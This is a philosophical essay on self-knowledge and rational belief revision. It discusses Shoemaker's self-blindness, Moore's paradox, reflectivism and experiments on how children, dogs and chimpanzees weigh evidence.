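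Shoemaker replied that people also take deliberate steps to resolve an inconsistency. A scientist with two conflicting results runs a further experiment, and Joan rings the library. In his view, such actions make sense only if the person believes that she has conflicting beliefs. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) explains his related argument about deliberation. When it isn't obvious how new evidence should change one's beliefs, one has to evaluate arguments, and which arguments are relevant depends on what one already believes. An argument that the library opens on Mondays matters to Joan because she believes that it doesn't. So she must have access to her beliefs to choose the right arguments.

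The telephone call is deliberate, but Joan's reason for making it need not be about her beliefs. She might think, "Either the leaflet is out of date or he has got the day wrong, and the librarian will know." This thought is metarepresentation, because it treats the leaflet and her brother as capable of error, but it is not about her own mind. A simpler creature might just wonder whether the place opens on Mondays and go to look. Joan also doesn't need a belief about her belief to notice the opposing argument, just as someone who expects silence notices a noise without first thinking about what she expected.

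Joan does need to think about her own beliefs to find out how she came to hold two that conflict, and what else she may have picked up just as carelessly. That ability is valuable, but it is harder to see why a creature that settles the question about Mondays by going to look, and never asks how it went wrong, has failed to revise its beliefs rationally.

### "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining"

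The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true. It may be raining while somebody indoors has no idea that it is. Shoemaker (2010), in *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge*, also gives Max Black's version, "Oysters are edible, but I don't believe that they are."

Shoemaker used Moore's paradox in a second argument against self-blindness. *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) divides the argument into steps. Shoemaker's example is a self-blind man called George, but suppose instead that Joan is self-blind and believes that the library is shut.

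1. Because she understands what belief is, she recognises that there is something wrong with saying "The library is shut but I don't believe that it is."
2. Because she is rational, she avoids saying such things.
3. She also recognises that she should give the same answer to "Do you believe that the library is shut?" as to "Is the library shut?"
4. If she continues like this, nothing she says or does will show that she lacks ordinary self-knowledge.
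5. But then nobody could be sure that self-blindness isn't the normal human condition. It is better to conclude that Joan was never self-blind.

Step 3 is plausible even for people with ordinary self-knowledge. If someone asked Joan whether she believes the library is shut, she would normally think about the library rather than search her mind. As Parrott points out, a self-blind person could also learn to say "I believe the keys are in my office" when she has only a hunch and wants to sound less than certain.

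Byrne and Paul doubt that a self-blind person could always pass for someone with ordinary self-knowledge. Suppose her cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, yet she notices that she is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would spoil. She has good evidence that it is raining, and her behaviour is good evidence that she doesn't believe it. The absurd sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" would seem true to her, and her puzzlement would reveal that she is self-blind. Shoemaker answered that her evidence about her own beliefs should include the fact that she has strong evidence of rain, since people with such evidence generally believe that it is raining. Byrne and Paul reply that having this evidence involves at least believing that the cat is wet. To take into account that she has it, she would already have to know something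 about what she believes, and a self-blind person can't take that knowledge for granted.

They also question step 5. If a self-blind person did behave like everyone else, she might only have found a good way to fake self-knowledge. People with red-green colour blindness don't see colours normally, yet they use "red" and "green" much as others do by relying on different cues, and nobody discovered the condition until 1798.

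Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. Joan could work out what she believes from the sort of evidence that other people have. That self-knowledge would explain why she avoids Moore's sentence, but it would not require introspection, so her good behaviour doesn't show that she isn't self-blind. Some philosophers and psychologists even accept what Shoemaker finds absurd. *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’* points out that Gopnik and Carruthers, who think that people have to infer their own attitudes, have proposed that something like self-blindness is the actual human condition.

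In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett discusses Kind's further objection that only a behaviourist has to deny that two people can differ mentally while behaving alike. Barnett isn't sure that this is fair to Shoemaker, who argued that natural selection could hardly have favoured people's capacity for self-knowledge if they would have behaved in exactly the same way without it.

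Barnett's own doubts concern Moore's paradox. He agrees that asserting the absurd sentence is normally irrational, but he doesn't think it follows that *believing* it is. Suppose Sadie is taking an exam that gives her a small bonus for each true statement she marks as true and a heavy penalty for each false one she marks as true. The first statement is "It will rain, but I, Sadie, don't believe that it will rain." Marking it as true would be evidence that she believes it will rain, in which case the second half is false. So she should leave it unmarked, even if all her other evidence supports it.

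Something similar can happen with a reasonable belief. Rachael has strong evidence that she is extremely risk-averse, and finds a statement on her exam that she is. But an extremely risk-averse person would not take the chance of marking it, so if Rachael does mark it, she gains a reason to think it false. She can therefore reasonably believe the statement even though it would be unreasonable for her to mark it. If Moore's sentence is like this, its absurdity when spoken is little evidence about whether a rational person has to know her own beliefs.

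The two statements still differ in an important way, because anybody who believes "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will" thereby believes that it will rain, and so is bound to be wrong. Barnett answers with a story in which an oracle whose predictions have always come true predicts that Sylvie will not now come to believe any new conjunctions (statements joined by "and"). Her evidence supports the conjunction "That is today's prediction, and it is true", which would become false as soon as she believed it. Barnett thinks that she should believe it anyway, if only for a moment.

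He admits that this is a tricky case, and many people will feel that it can't be reasonable to adopt a belief that one can see would be false. His second defence is that if Sylvie can reasonably believe each half of the conjunction while declining to believe the whole, a self-blind person could do the same with Moore's sentence. She could reasonably believe that it will rain and also, mistakenly, that she doesn't believe it. Either way, Moore's paradox would not show that rational people must be right about what they believe.

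### What follows if self-blindness is impossible

Shoemaker concluded that a belief and the belief that one has it cannot be entirely separate. He argued that if beliefs were independent of our knowledge of them, as trees and mountains are independent of our seeing them, they could exist in a person who was unable to know them in the usual way. He later held that if a creature is rational and has the right concepts, having the first belief is enough for having the second. Parrott agrees that such self-blindness is probably impossible but rejects the conclusion that the two beliefs are not entirely separate. Parrott replies that beliefs are properties of people, and two properties can be separate even though people of a certain kind cannot have one without the other.

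In Parrott's view, rationality rules out self-blindness. When a rational person says that she believes something, she takes her belief to depend on reasons for thinking it true. Observing her own behaviour could not give her this view of it. Parrott imagines noticing that he checks his locks more often than he used to, walks home very quickly and keeps looking over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it *is* unsafe. Someone who learned of all her beliefs this way would have to allow that there might be no good reasons for any of them.

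All these arguments apply only to creatures that have the concept of belief. By definition, a self-blind person has this concept and lacks only the usual way of applying it to herself. If nobody could be self-blind, it would follow that rational creatures with the concept must have first-person access to their beliefs, but not that rational creatures must have the concept. A gazelle that believes there is a predator in the bushes, but has no idea what a belief is, is not self-blind in Shoemaker's sense. Parrott's argument is similarly restricted to people who can attribute beliefs to themselves.

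The Notre Dame guide raises a version of this problem, asking why Shoemaker's opponent couldn't simply point to a lower animal that has sensations but no beliefs about them. The guide also suggests that the concept of belief may be what rules out self-blindness, because being able to apply the concept directly to oneself may be part of having it. That would be a significant discovery about the concept and would count against Carruthers, but it would leave open whether a creature needs the concept to be rational.

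### Reasoning and reasoning critically

Tyler Burge links self-knowledge to what he calls critical reasoning. Someone reasons critically when they recognise their reasons as reasons, and check, weigh and criticise them. Joan does this when she thinks, "I only believe that the library never opens on Mondays because of that leaflet, and it must be five years old." Burge writes that much reasoning is "blind, poorly accessible, and unaware", and he allows that animals and young children reason without reasoning critically.

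Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, reconstructs his argument along these lines:

1. Rational agents have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as making their beliefs fit the evidence.
2. Satisfying some of these norms requires reasoning critically about one's attitudes.
3. Nobody can reason critically about her attitudes unless she can know them in a way that does not rest on empirical evidence.
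4. If someone has an obligation to do something, she can do it.
5. So rational agents can know their attitudes in this way.

Burge calls the result an *entitlement*, a kind of warrant that a person can have without being able to explain it. Joan is entitled to rely on her judgement that she believes the library never opens on Mondays, because she needs such judgements to reason as she should. The judgements must also be reliable in normal circumstances.

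Burge supports step 3 with the example of a juror who believes that the defendant is guilty, realises that the evidence is very weak, and finds that he still has the belief. The juror then has to look for a way to get rid of it. Burge thinks this isn't critical reasoning, because the juror is treating his belief as he might treat an object in front of him. When Joan decides that the leaflet is worthless, she doesn't have to do anything more to stop believing what she read in it. Her verdict and her belief belong to a single point of view, and Burge argues that they couldn't if she knew her beliefs only by observing them.

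Gertler agrees that Joan and the juror are in different positions, but denies that the difference lies in how they know their beliefs. She compares them with Corporal Sebastian Gallegos, an American marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan and was learning to use a robotic one. To bend its elbow, he had to think about contracting a muscle that no longer existed. Before his injury, Gallegos would simply have saluted if an officer had come into the room. With the new arm, he would have had the same reason to salute, but would have needed to think first about how to do it.

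In the same way, a juror might have to imagine repeatedly that the defendant was at home in bed at the time of the crime, until his belief that the defendant is guilty fades. Joan's judgement that the leaflet is worthless, by contrast, removes her belief directly. Gertler holds that this directness is enough for critical reasoning, provided the reasons are of the right kind. She adds the proviso because someone could train herself to drop upsetting thoughts just as directly, and that would be wishful thinking. On this account, Joan could have learned what she believes through introspection, or even by observing her own behaviour, and still have reasoned critically.

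Burge might reply that a direct cause is still only a cause, so it would be a lucky accident that Joan's verdict had any effect on her belief. Gertler answers that a causal connection can also be rational, as it is here, because the evidence requires Joan to drop the belief. Gertler concedes that the belief might have survived the verdict, but beliefs often do, and people whose beliefs persist in this way are reasoning less well than they should. This seems a good reply to step 3, since people who occasionally have to talk themselves out of a prejudice are not otherwise alienated from their own minds.

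Their disagreement matters little to the question about rationality, because both accept that a critical reasoner must know what she believes. To extend the argument to every rational creature, one would have to claim that they are all obliged to reason critically. But step 4 counts against this claim. If nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do, a creature that cannot reason critically is not obliged to do so, though it may still fit its beliefs to the evidence very well.

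### "Should I believe this?"

Christine Korsgaard, Matthew Boyle and Eric Marcus think that being able to ask "Should I believe this?" affects all of a person's beliefs, including those she has never questioned. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask what critical reasoning adds to a mind that already has beliefs.

Korsgaard starts from the idea that human beings can step back from how things strike them and ask whether that gives them a reason. An animal that hears a rustle is simply moved by it, whereas Joan can ask whether to believe her brother's story. Because she can ask, she can be called to account even for accepting it without question. Korsgaard describes rational beliefs as "active states of normative commitment". By believing that the library never opens on Mondays, Joan takes a position that she would have to defend or abandon if challenged.

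Boyle objects to the idea that a human mind is an animal mind with a capacity for reflection added. He thinks the capacity changes what believing is. According to Parrott, Boyle regards having a belief and believing that one has it as different aspects of a single state. Marcus goes further and holds that to believe something is to see it as what one ought to believe, and that nobody can believe something without knowing that they believe it.

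If they are right, Joan's beliefs are of a different kind from the gazelle's, even when she revises them automatically. This answers the objection that most revision is automatic, because her automatic revisions would still be those of a reflective mind. But even if human beliefs are of a special kind, animals may still have beliefs of another kind and revise them as the evidence warrants.

Marcus's claim also has to account for people who seem to be wrong about what they believe. Joan may sincerely say that she no longer trusts the leaflet, yet never try the library on a Monday. Marcus could say that she is acting from habit, or that she has contradictory beliefs and knows about both. Parrott takes the more natural view that people are sometimes ignorant or mistaken about their beliefs, and counts this as a reason to think that having a belief is separate from knowing that one has it.

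In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith criticises the tendency to make reflection central to rationality. His main target is reflectivism, the view that rational belief depends on an ability to reflect on reasons. Reflectivists often argue that a belief nobody has examined may be unreliable and therefore needs checking. Suppose Joan examines her belief about Mondays and decides that the leaflet is a good enough source. Kornblith points out that this verdict is another belief, and that the process that produced it might be unreliable too. If the original belief needed checking, so does the verdict, and so does whatever Joan uses to check it, without end. If the verdict can be reliable without a check, it is not clear why the original belief couldn't have been.

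Kornblith also appeals to psychology. Reflection would probably not have helped Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers notice that position had guided their choice of stockings. They would have thought about the fabric, found it excellent and become more confident. Kornblith thinks that when people examine their own reasons, they tend to produce a justification for what they already think. If Joan believes her brother mainly because she is fond of him, she may decide on reflection that he has a remarkable memory.

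The usual reply to the regress is that reflectivism requires only the ability to reflect, not an endless series of reflections. Joan must be able to question any of her beliefs, but she need not have questioned them all. This stops the regress, but Kornblith can ask how an unused ability improves a belief, since a lucky guess doesn't become rational just because the person could have checked it.

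Korsgaard and Boyle can reply that their view has always been that the capacity for reflection makes people answerable for their beliefs, whether or not it also makes those beliefs more reliable. This reply is reasonable, but it makes reflectivism a view about responsibility. Someone could accept that view and still think that an animal's unreflective beliefs respond well to evidence. Melis and Monsó would go further, since they suspect that animals can weigh evidence without thinking about their own beliefs.

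Defenders of reflection can also accept the psychological evidence without giving up their view. People who know that position influences choices can allow for it, and the psychologists who discovered the effect did so by examining evidence critically. Rationalising is a sign of caring about reasons, because someone who didn't care whether she had good ones would have no motive to invent them. Kornblith can accept all this, since he allows that reflection sometimes helps. His evidence counts against the assumption that reflection reliably improves beliefs, which damages the position of reflectivists who recommend it as a safeguard much more than it damages Korsgaard's or Boyle's.

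### The Reflective Rationality Thesis

Most of these arguments share the claim that to revise beliefs rationally, a creature must be able to form true beliefs about its own beliefs. This is called the *Reflective Rationality Thesis*. Beliefs often seem to adjust to evidence by themselves, whereas Joan has to know how much she spends and earns to adjust her spending to her income. The thesis can seem obvious if one supposes that she must likewise know about her beliefs and her evidence to adjust one to the other.

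A more interesting argument for the thesis begins with a paradox about changing one's mind. Joan believes that the library never opens on Mondays, and her brother's story is evidence against this. If her belief is true, the story is misleading, because it supports something false. As long as she holds the belief, then, she should regard the story and any other evidence against it as misleading. But if she thinks the story is misleading, she can't see why it should affect her view. She could appreciate its importance after giving up the belief, but then she would not have given it up *because* she appreciated the evidence. So it seems that nobody can ever change their own mind by appreciating evidence against what they believe.

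The proposed solution is that Joan can take account of the fact that she has the belief. She can think, "I believe that the library never opens on Mondays. But if he is right, it would still seem to me that it never opens, because false beliefs seem true to the people who hold them. So it would be risky to dismiss his story just because it conflicts with what I believe." This gives her a reason to take the story seriously while she still thinks it is false. Knowing that people in general have false beliefs would not be enough, because she has to recognise that what she is treating as a fact about the library is also one of her own beliefs.

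This describes well how an open-minded person may think. It supports the Reflective Rationality Thesis only if rational revision always requires appreciating why the evidence matters, and only if the paradox has no other solution. Both conditions are doubtful. A gazelle that hears a rustle changes its mind appropriately, and it is not obvious that it must first appreciate why rustles matter. Defenders can reply that people at least *sometimes* change their minds by appreciating contrary evidence, so the paradox still needs a solution. That is true, but the argument then covers only one way of rationally revising beliefs.

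Degrees of confidence offer another solution. Suppose that Joan is 90% confident that the library was shut last Monday. She thinks that there is a 90% chance her brother would say it was open if it was, and a 5% chance that he would say so if it was shut. When he says that it was open, her confidence that he is right should rise from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. In this calculation she treats his statement as relevant from the start, although she thought that the library was probably shut. She has to consider the library and her brother's reliability, but not her own beliefs.

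Defenders answer that believing something is more than having high confidence in it. To believe that the library never opens on Mondays is to treat the question as settled and act accordingly, even if one isn't absolutely certain. Perhaps so, but a creature might be able to reopen a question when it meets strong enough evidence, without first noticing that it had treated the question as settled. People seem to do this when they keep walking to the same bus stop until they see a notice that it has closed.

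Sturgeon (2022), in *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness*, defends a more limited claim. He distinguishes rational beliefs for which a person deserves credit from those for which she doesn't. Inspector Clouseau, the film detective, always ends up with plenty of evidence for whatever he believes about a case, but only by luck, so he deserves no credit for having beliefs that fit the evidence. Sturgeon calls rationality *agential* when it results from the believer's own efforts, and he argues that agential rationality over time requires people to keep a sort of running record of how they came by their beliefs.

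He illustrates this with a puzzle. Suppose someone believes there are apples in the fridge and infers that there are apples or oranges in it. She then looks and sees no apples. If she still believes there are apples or oranges, she can infer that there are oranges. That would be silly, since her only reason for believing there were apples or oranges was her belief that there were apples. But if her partner had told her, after unpacking the shopping, that there were apples or oranges, the same inference would be sensible. She has the same beliefs about the fridge in both cases, and the only difference is where one of them came from.

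Sturgeon then imagines Una, who is like other people except that she cannot think about her own mind. She has no record of where her belief about apples or oranges came from, so she concludes that there are oranges. Sturgeon says this is rational *for her*. She has a similar difficulty with undermining evidence. If she relies on a poll to decide how a neighbourhood votes and then learns, as the pollster in Texas did, that the respondents tossed coins, she will accept that the poll is worthless. But she doesn't know that her belief about the neighbourhood came from the poll, so she keeps the belief.

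According to Sturgeon, higher-order awareness also explains how it can be rational to keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. Joan may have forgotten the leaflet by the time she meets her brother. To have a reason to keep believing that the library never opens on Mondays, she needs at least some awareness that she first believed it on good grounds.

This argument is weak because a mind could keep track of where its beliefs came from without thinking about them. Changing one figure in a spreadsheet changes every total that depends on it, without any further entry describing those connections. A creature whose beliefs were connected in this way would stop believing in the apples or oranges as soon as it stopped believing in the apples. It would avoid Una's mistake, although it would have no more idea than she has of what a belief is.

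Sturgeon could reply that such a creature deserves no credit for its good results, because its connections alone produce them. His conclusion is only about agential rationality, and he allows that Una's belief about the neighbourhood might be irrational in another sense. But it isn't clear that thinking about one's beliefs is the only way to deserve credit. The creature may have learned its connections, as when an animal that has often gone hungry stops relying on a poor sign of food. That change is not a fluke like Clouseau's, and it is hard to say why the animal should get no credit for it while Joan gets credit for remembering her leaflet.

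## Evidence that one's evidence is bad

An animal that stops relying on a poor sign of food may have learned to ignore it, or may have judged it unreliable. Melis, Monsó and Blakey think that judging a source of evidence to be unreliable is a basic form of reflection on reasons, and that a creature can do it without thinking about thoughts. If they are right, some animals and very young children could meet the reflectivists' own standard of rationality without higher-order states.

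### How Sam loses a colleague's trust

Suppose Sam, the colleague who missed the meeting and the lunch and never sent the document, now promises to bring a cake. Someone who has learned not to trust him recognises that his promise would normally be evidence that he will bring one, but judges that it is likely to mislead her. Melis and Monsó think this is enough for reflection on reasons, because she has identified a piece of evidence and assessed it. The gazelle at the waterhole did neither. The rustle in the bushes bore directly on whether a predator was near, whereas Sam's record bears on whether to trust his promise, which is itself evidence.

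According to Melis and Blakey, she reached her verdict on Sam by applying her ability to respond to evidence a second time, to the beliefs it had already produced. They compare this ability to a mathematical function, which takes inputs and gives an output. When she sees that Sam is not at the meeting, that one piece of evidence is the input and one belief is the output. Several such beliefs then serve as inputs together, and the output is her conclusion that he is unreliable.

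She can state the facts behind her verdict in terms of what Sam said, even though he caused a false belief each time. He said he would be at the meeting, and he wasn't. This is metarepresentation, but it needn't involve thoughts about thoughts, because his statements are public representations, like the traveller's map.

The objection that evidence is always evidence for believing something is harder to answer. Melis and Blakey reply that a partial grasp of evidence is enough to begin with, because children acquire concepts gradually. A child may pick out glasses correctly, and think that the red glass is taller than the blue one, before she can explain that glasses are for drinking from and have no handle. She may still confuse glasses with cups. They argue that she can similarly regard Sam's statements as bad before she understands what they are evidence for.

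The comparison with glasses also exposes a difficulty. Glasses come in many colours and sizes, so a child who groups them together is probably classifying them as glasses. But Sam's statements all come from Sam, so a child who distrusts them may be using only the category of things that Sam says. She would show a better grasp of *evidence* if she grouped Sam's word with a slow clock and false footprints. Melis and Blakey can allow that children eventually do this, but it takes more than generalising about one person.

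A reflectivist could accept all this and still say that the child becomes rational only later, when she can think "I believe this because of that". Melis and Blakey answer that if reflection uses only mechanisms that unreflective creatures already have, reflective and unreflective minds don't differ in kind. Reflection may well develop this way, but that doesn't settle how much reflection rationality requires, just as learning multiplication through repeated addition doesn't settle whether a job requires multiplication.

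### Children and animals with bad informants

A creature can stop following a bad informant without judging him unreliable. Melis and Monsó point out that it may just grow tired of searching where he points and finding nothing. They suggest watching how it responds to the same informant in a new situation. If it refuses to follow him the first time, but readily follows someone who has been reliable, it probably remembers him as unreliable and expects his clues to mislead.

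Some studies of children come close to this test. In one by Koenig and colleagues (2004), which Melis and Blakey describe, three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another make mistakes such as calling a shoe a ball. Children of both ages did better than chance at saying who had been wrong. Many also preferred the accurate adult's name for an unfamiliar object. But both parts of the study were about names, so the children may only have learned to associate one adult with wrong names.

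Kidd and colleagues (2013) had an experimenter promise three- to five-year-olds something special, such as new crayons, and then either bring it or fail to. The children then chose between eating one marshmallow immediately and waiting for two. Those whose experimenter had kept her promise waited 12 minutes on average, and the others gave up after about 3. Melis and Blakey note that each child met only one kind of experimenter, so the impatient children may simply have had a bad feeling about theirs.

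Vervet monkeys make a "wrr" call when another group appears and a "chutter" during aggressive encounters with other groups. Cheney and Seyfarth (1988) repeatedly played a recording of one monkey's wrr from a hidden speaker when no other group was near. Listeners came to pay it little attention, though they still responded fully to wrrs from other monkeys. They then quickly lost interest in the first monkey's chutters as well. Melis and Monsó think the second call may count as a new situation. But both calls concern other groups, so the listeners could have learned that no rivals appear when this monkey calls. Melis and Monsó also acknowledge that the monkeys paid less attention to the new call but did not ignore it from the start.

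Dogs can lose trust in a particular person. In an experiment by Takaoka and colleagues (2015), someone gave dogs accurate clues, then misleading ones, then accurate ones again. In the third stage the dogs tended not to follow the clues, but they did follow them when a new person took over for that stage. Boredom with the game therefore doesn't explain the result, though boredom with the first person might.

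Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, designed an experiment to look for judgements about a source. They tested 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Each had to find a reward behind one of two screens. A reliable informant always indicated the right screen, while an unreliable one was right only half the time. The informants first gave clues by crouching behind a screen, later by lifting a container above one, and finally by making a sound on one side. A child or animal that had judged the unreliable informant to be a bad source should have been suspicious the first time that person used a new kind of clue.

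None of the three groups followed the reliable informant more than the unreliable one, even on the first trial with a new kind of clue. In later tasks, where the two informants appeared side by side, the children and animals chose the reliable one 49.78% of the time, almost exactly at chance. All three groups followed both informants less as the experiment went on, the children most of all. They may have decided that neither informant was worth trusting, or just become less sure what to do. Blakey and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations.

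This is weak evidence that young children and animals cannot judge a source unreliable. For most of the experiment, they had nothing to gain by ignoring the unreliable informant, since guessing is also right half the time, and they encountered only eight misleading clues. Such details seem to matter a lot even for adults. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) gave 120 students a similar task on a tablet. After a wrong choice, half of the students saw a cross and then the reward in the other place, while the other half just saw no reward. On average, both groups followed the reliable informant more, but only 20 of the 60 students with clear feedback and 5 of the 60 with weak feedback clearly learned to tell the two informants apart. All of these students presumably understood that people can be unreliable,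 so a child or animal that fails the task may understand it too.

Evidence can also mislead when no informant is involved. Krachun and colleagues (2016) let chimpanzees choose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee passed. They had probably not just learned to take the smaller-looking grape, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such a rule. Some also passed tests with a mirror that made a group of grapes look more numerous and with coloured filters that changed how boxes looked. Melis and Monsó see signs here that chimpanzees have thoughts like "it only *seems* small", which would treat a view as misleading evidence. But a chimpanzee that had learned what the lens does might think only that there is a big grape behind it. Similarly, a person picking a coin out of a pool can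 reach deeper than the coin appears to be without thinking about appearances.

O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) gave apes two views into each of two boxes, one of which held a bigger reward. The apes chose a box after the first view and then saw the second. When a lens made the two views conflict, they were more likely to peer in from above before making a final choice. Melis and Monsó accept that an ape could do this without thinking about its evidence. Conflicting views would leave it unsure which reward was bigger, which would be enough reason to look again.

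### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The most detailed experiments on how animals weigh evidence took place at a chimpanzee sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) report that chimpanzees changed their minds as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted.

In the first two experiments, each chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one box and chose a box, then received a clue that it was in another and chose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes both experiments. In the first, the weak clue was the sound of something moving when the experimenter shook a box, and the strong clue was a view into the other box through glass. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box, and the strong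 clue was the rattle of a plastic capsule containing peanuts. Some trials had only one clue and one choice, so the chimpanzees could not tell in advance whether their first choice would count.

The 15 chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports chi-squared values for this difference of 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second, and values this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The order of the clues would have made no difference if the chimpanzees had always followed the latest clue or always kept their first choice. Sound was the weak clue in one experiment and the strong clue in the other, so the chimpanzees were not simply trusting their eyes over their ears.

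The third experiment added an empty box. The chimpanzees received a strong clue about one box and a weak clue about another, then the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that they mostly preferred the box with the weak clue to the empty one. They had evidently kept the weak clue in mind while the box with the strong clue looked more promising.

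The fourth experiment tested how chimpanzees respond to redundant evidence. After giving the strong and weak clues, the experimenter either rattled the weak-clue box again or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece of food drop into it. According to Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, the chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds after the new sound than after the repeated one. This suggests that they did not just count clues, although the prospect of more food may also have made the box more attractive.

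The fifth experiment tested undermining evidence with 22 chimpanzees. In the visual version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, which could explain the view even if there was no food, or a fully transparent screen, which left the clue as good as before. In the sound version, a chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could explain the rattle, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (chi-squared 16.27, p below .001). The effect was about the same in both versions.

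*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also describes an experiment with a competitor, which was not among the five in the *Science* paper. A chimpanzee chose a box with or without evidence, and then a competitor chose the other box, also with or without evidence. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had evidence even when she could not see what it was. She was more likely to change her mind when only the competitor had evidence than when only she did. This result is weaker than the others, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

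Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence metacognitively, "within a reflective process". Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees but takes no view on exactly what the chimpanzees were thinking.

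### What the stone explains

Thoughts about boxes, food and stones may be enough to explain the results. Suppose that a box holds food with probability 0.5 and a stone with probability 0.2, that neither makes the other more or less likely, and that the box rattles if it holds either. It is silent only when it holds neither, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of a rattle is 0.6. Since every box with food rattles, the probability of food after a rattle is

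0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

Now the experimenter takes out a stone. The box would have rattled whether or not it also held food, so the rattle is no longer evidence of food, and the probability of food goes back to 0.5. If she takes out a leaf instead, the probability stays at 0.83, because a leaf would not have made the box rattle.

If the probability only returned to 0.5, a chimpanzee would be indifferent between the two boxes, so some other clue must favour the second box to explain why she switches. Suppose that a trail of peanuts leads to that box, that the food is in exactly one of the boxes, and that such a trail is twice as likely to lead to the box with the food as to the other one. The rattle favours the first box by 5 to 1 and the trail favours the second by 2 to 1. Together they give the first box odds of 5 to 2, or a probability of about 0.71, so the chimpanzee should choose it. The stone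 cancels the effect of the rattle, which leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the second box, so she should switch.

The picture of the apple works in the same way, with a blurry view in place of a rattle. Similar reasoning covers the other experiments. A creature that weighs two clues by their strength gets the same answer whichever comes first. Shaking a box again gives no new evidence, because a box that has rattled once will rattle again whatever is in it. A competitor's choice of a box is a good sign of food if the competitor has looked inside first, just as a dog's scratching at a cupboard might be.

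Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* presents the undermining experiment as a test of whether chimpanzees are aware of the reasons for their beliefs. In the reasoning Engelmann described to 404 Media, the chimpanzee used to believe that there was food in the box because she heard it, but the stone defeats that evidence, so she has to give up the belief. He added that this takes him ten seconds to explain even with language. But a chimpanzee could make the same choice by thinking "The stone made that noise", which is not a thought about a belief or evidence.

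Remembering that the box rattled is enough for her to undo the effect of the rattle, even if she doesn't know that her confidence came from it. With the rattle, the stone and any clue about the other box in mind, she can work out again where the food is likely to be, without asking what she thought a moment ago or why.

This would still be impressive reasoning. She has to remember the noise, know that stones rattle and leaves don't, and put the two together. A chimpanzee that merely disliked finding something inedible would have switched after seeing the leaf too.

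Melis and his colleagues have a partial answer to the simpler explanation. If reflection grows out of unreflective abilities, then, as Blakey and colleagues observe, an unreflective explanation will presumably always be available in principle, so its availability cannot prove that a creature is not reflecting. But the stone test gives little reason to prefer the reflective explanation. It also differs from the case of Sam, because the stone explains a single rattle without casting doubt on any other clue.

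Suppose instead that an experimenter repeatedly fools a chimpanzee by rattling stones to sound like food and by showing it pictures of food as if they were the real thing. Suppose the chimpanzee then hesitates the first time this experimenter lays a trail of peanuts, but trusts the same trail from someone else and still expects the first experimenter to hand over food that it can see. Rattles, views and trails have little in common except that they are signs of food, so a chimpanzee that distrusted all of them when they came from one person would have something close to a general category of evidence.

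A program with one variable each for the food, the stone and the rattle can do the same calculation as a chimpanzee working out what made the noise. Korsgaard is unlikely to accept this calculation as what she means by stepping back and asking whether to believe something. Someone who did count it as assessing evidence would conclude that chimpanzees reflect on reasons and that reflection does not require higher-order states.

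### Doubting one's own reasoning

An explanation in terms of boxes and stones is much less plausible when the evidence is about the thinker. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a junior doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that she has been awake for 36 hours. She knows that people reason worse when they are short of sleep, so she becomes less confident in the diagnosis and decides to check it, even though her lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence because it concerns how well a person has reasoned or can reason.

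The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) discusses a pilot called Aisha, who is wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other, to a degree of 0.99. She does the calculation and correctly concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying so high that she may be short of oxygen, a condition that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling perfectly clear-headed. At this altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. If she takes this into account, her confidence that she has enough fuel should be

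0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

Anyone who heard the rattle should become less confident about the food on seeing the stone. But a friend on the ground with the same gauge readings has no reason to doubt the fuel just because the altitude may have left *Aisha* short of oxygen. As Christensen points out, the force of higher-order evidence often depends on who is doing the thinking. A model of the world that contained only the plane, the fuel, the gauges and Hawaii would give Aisha no reason to change her mind.

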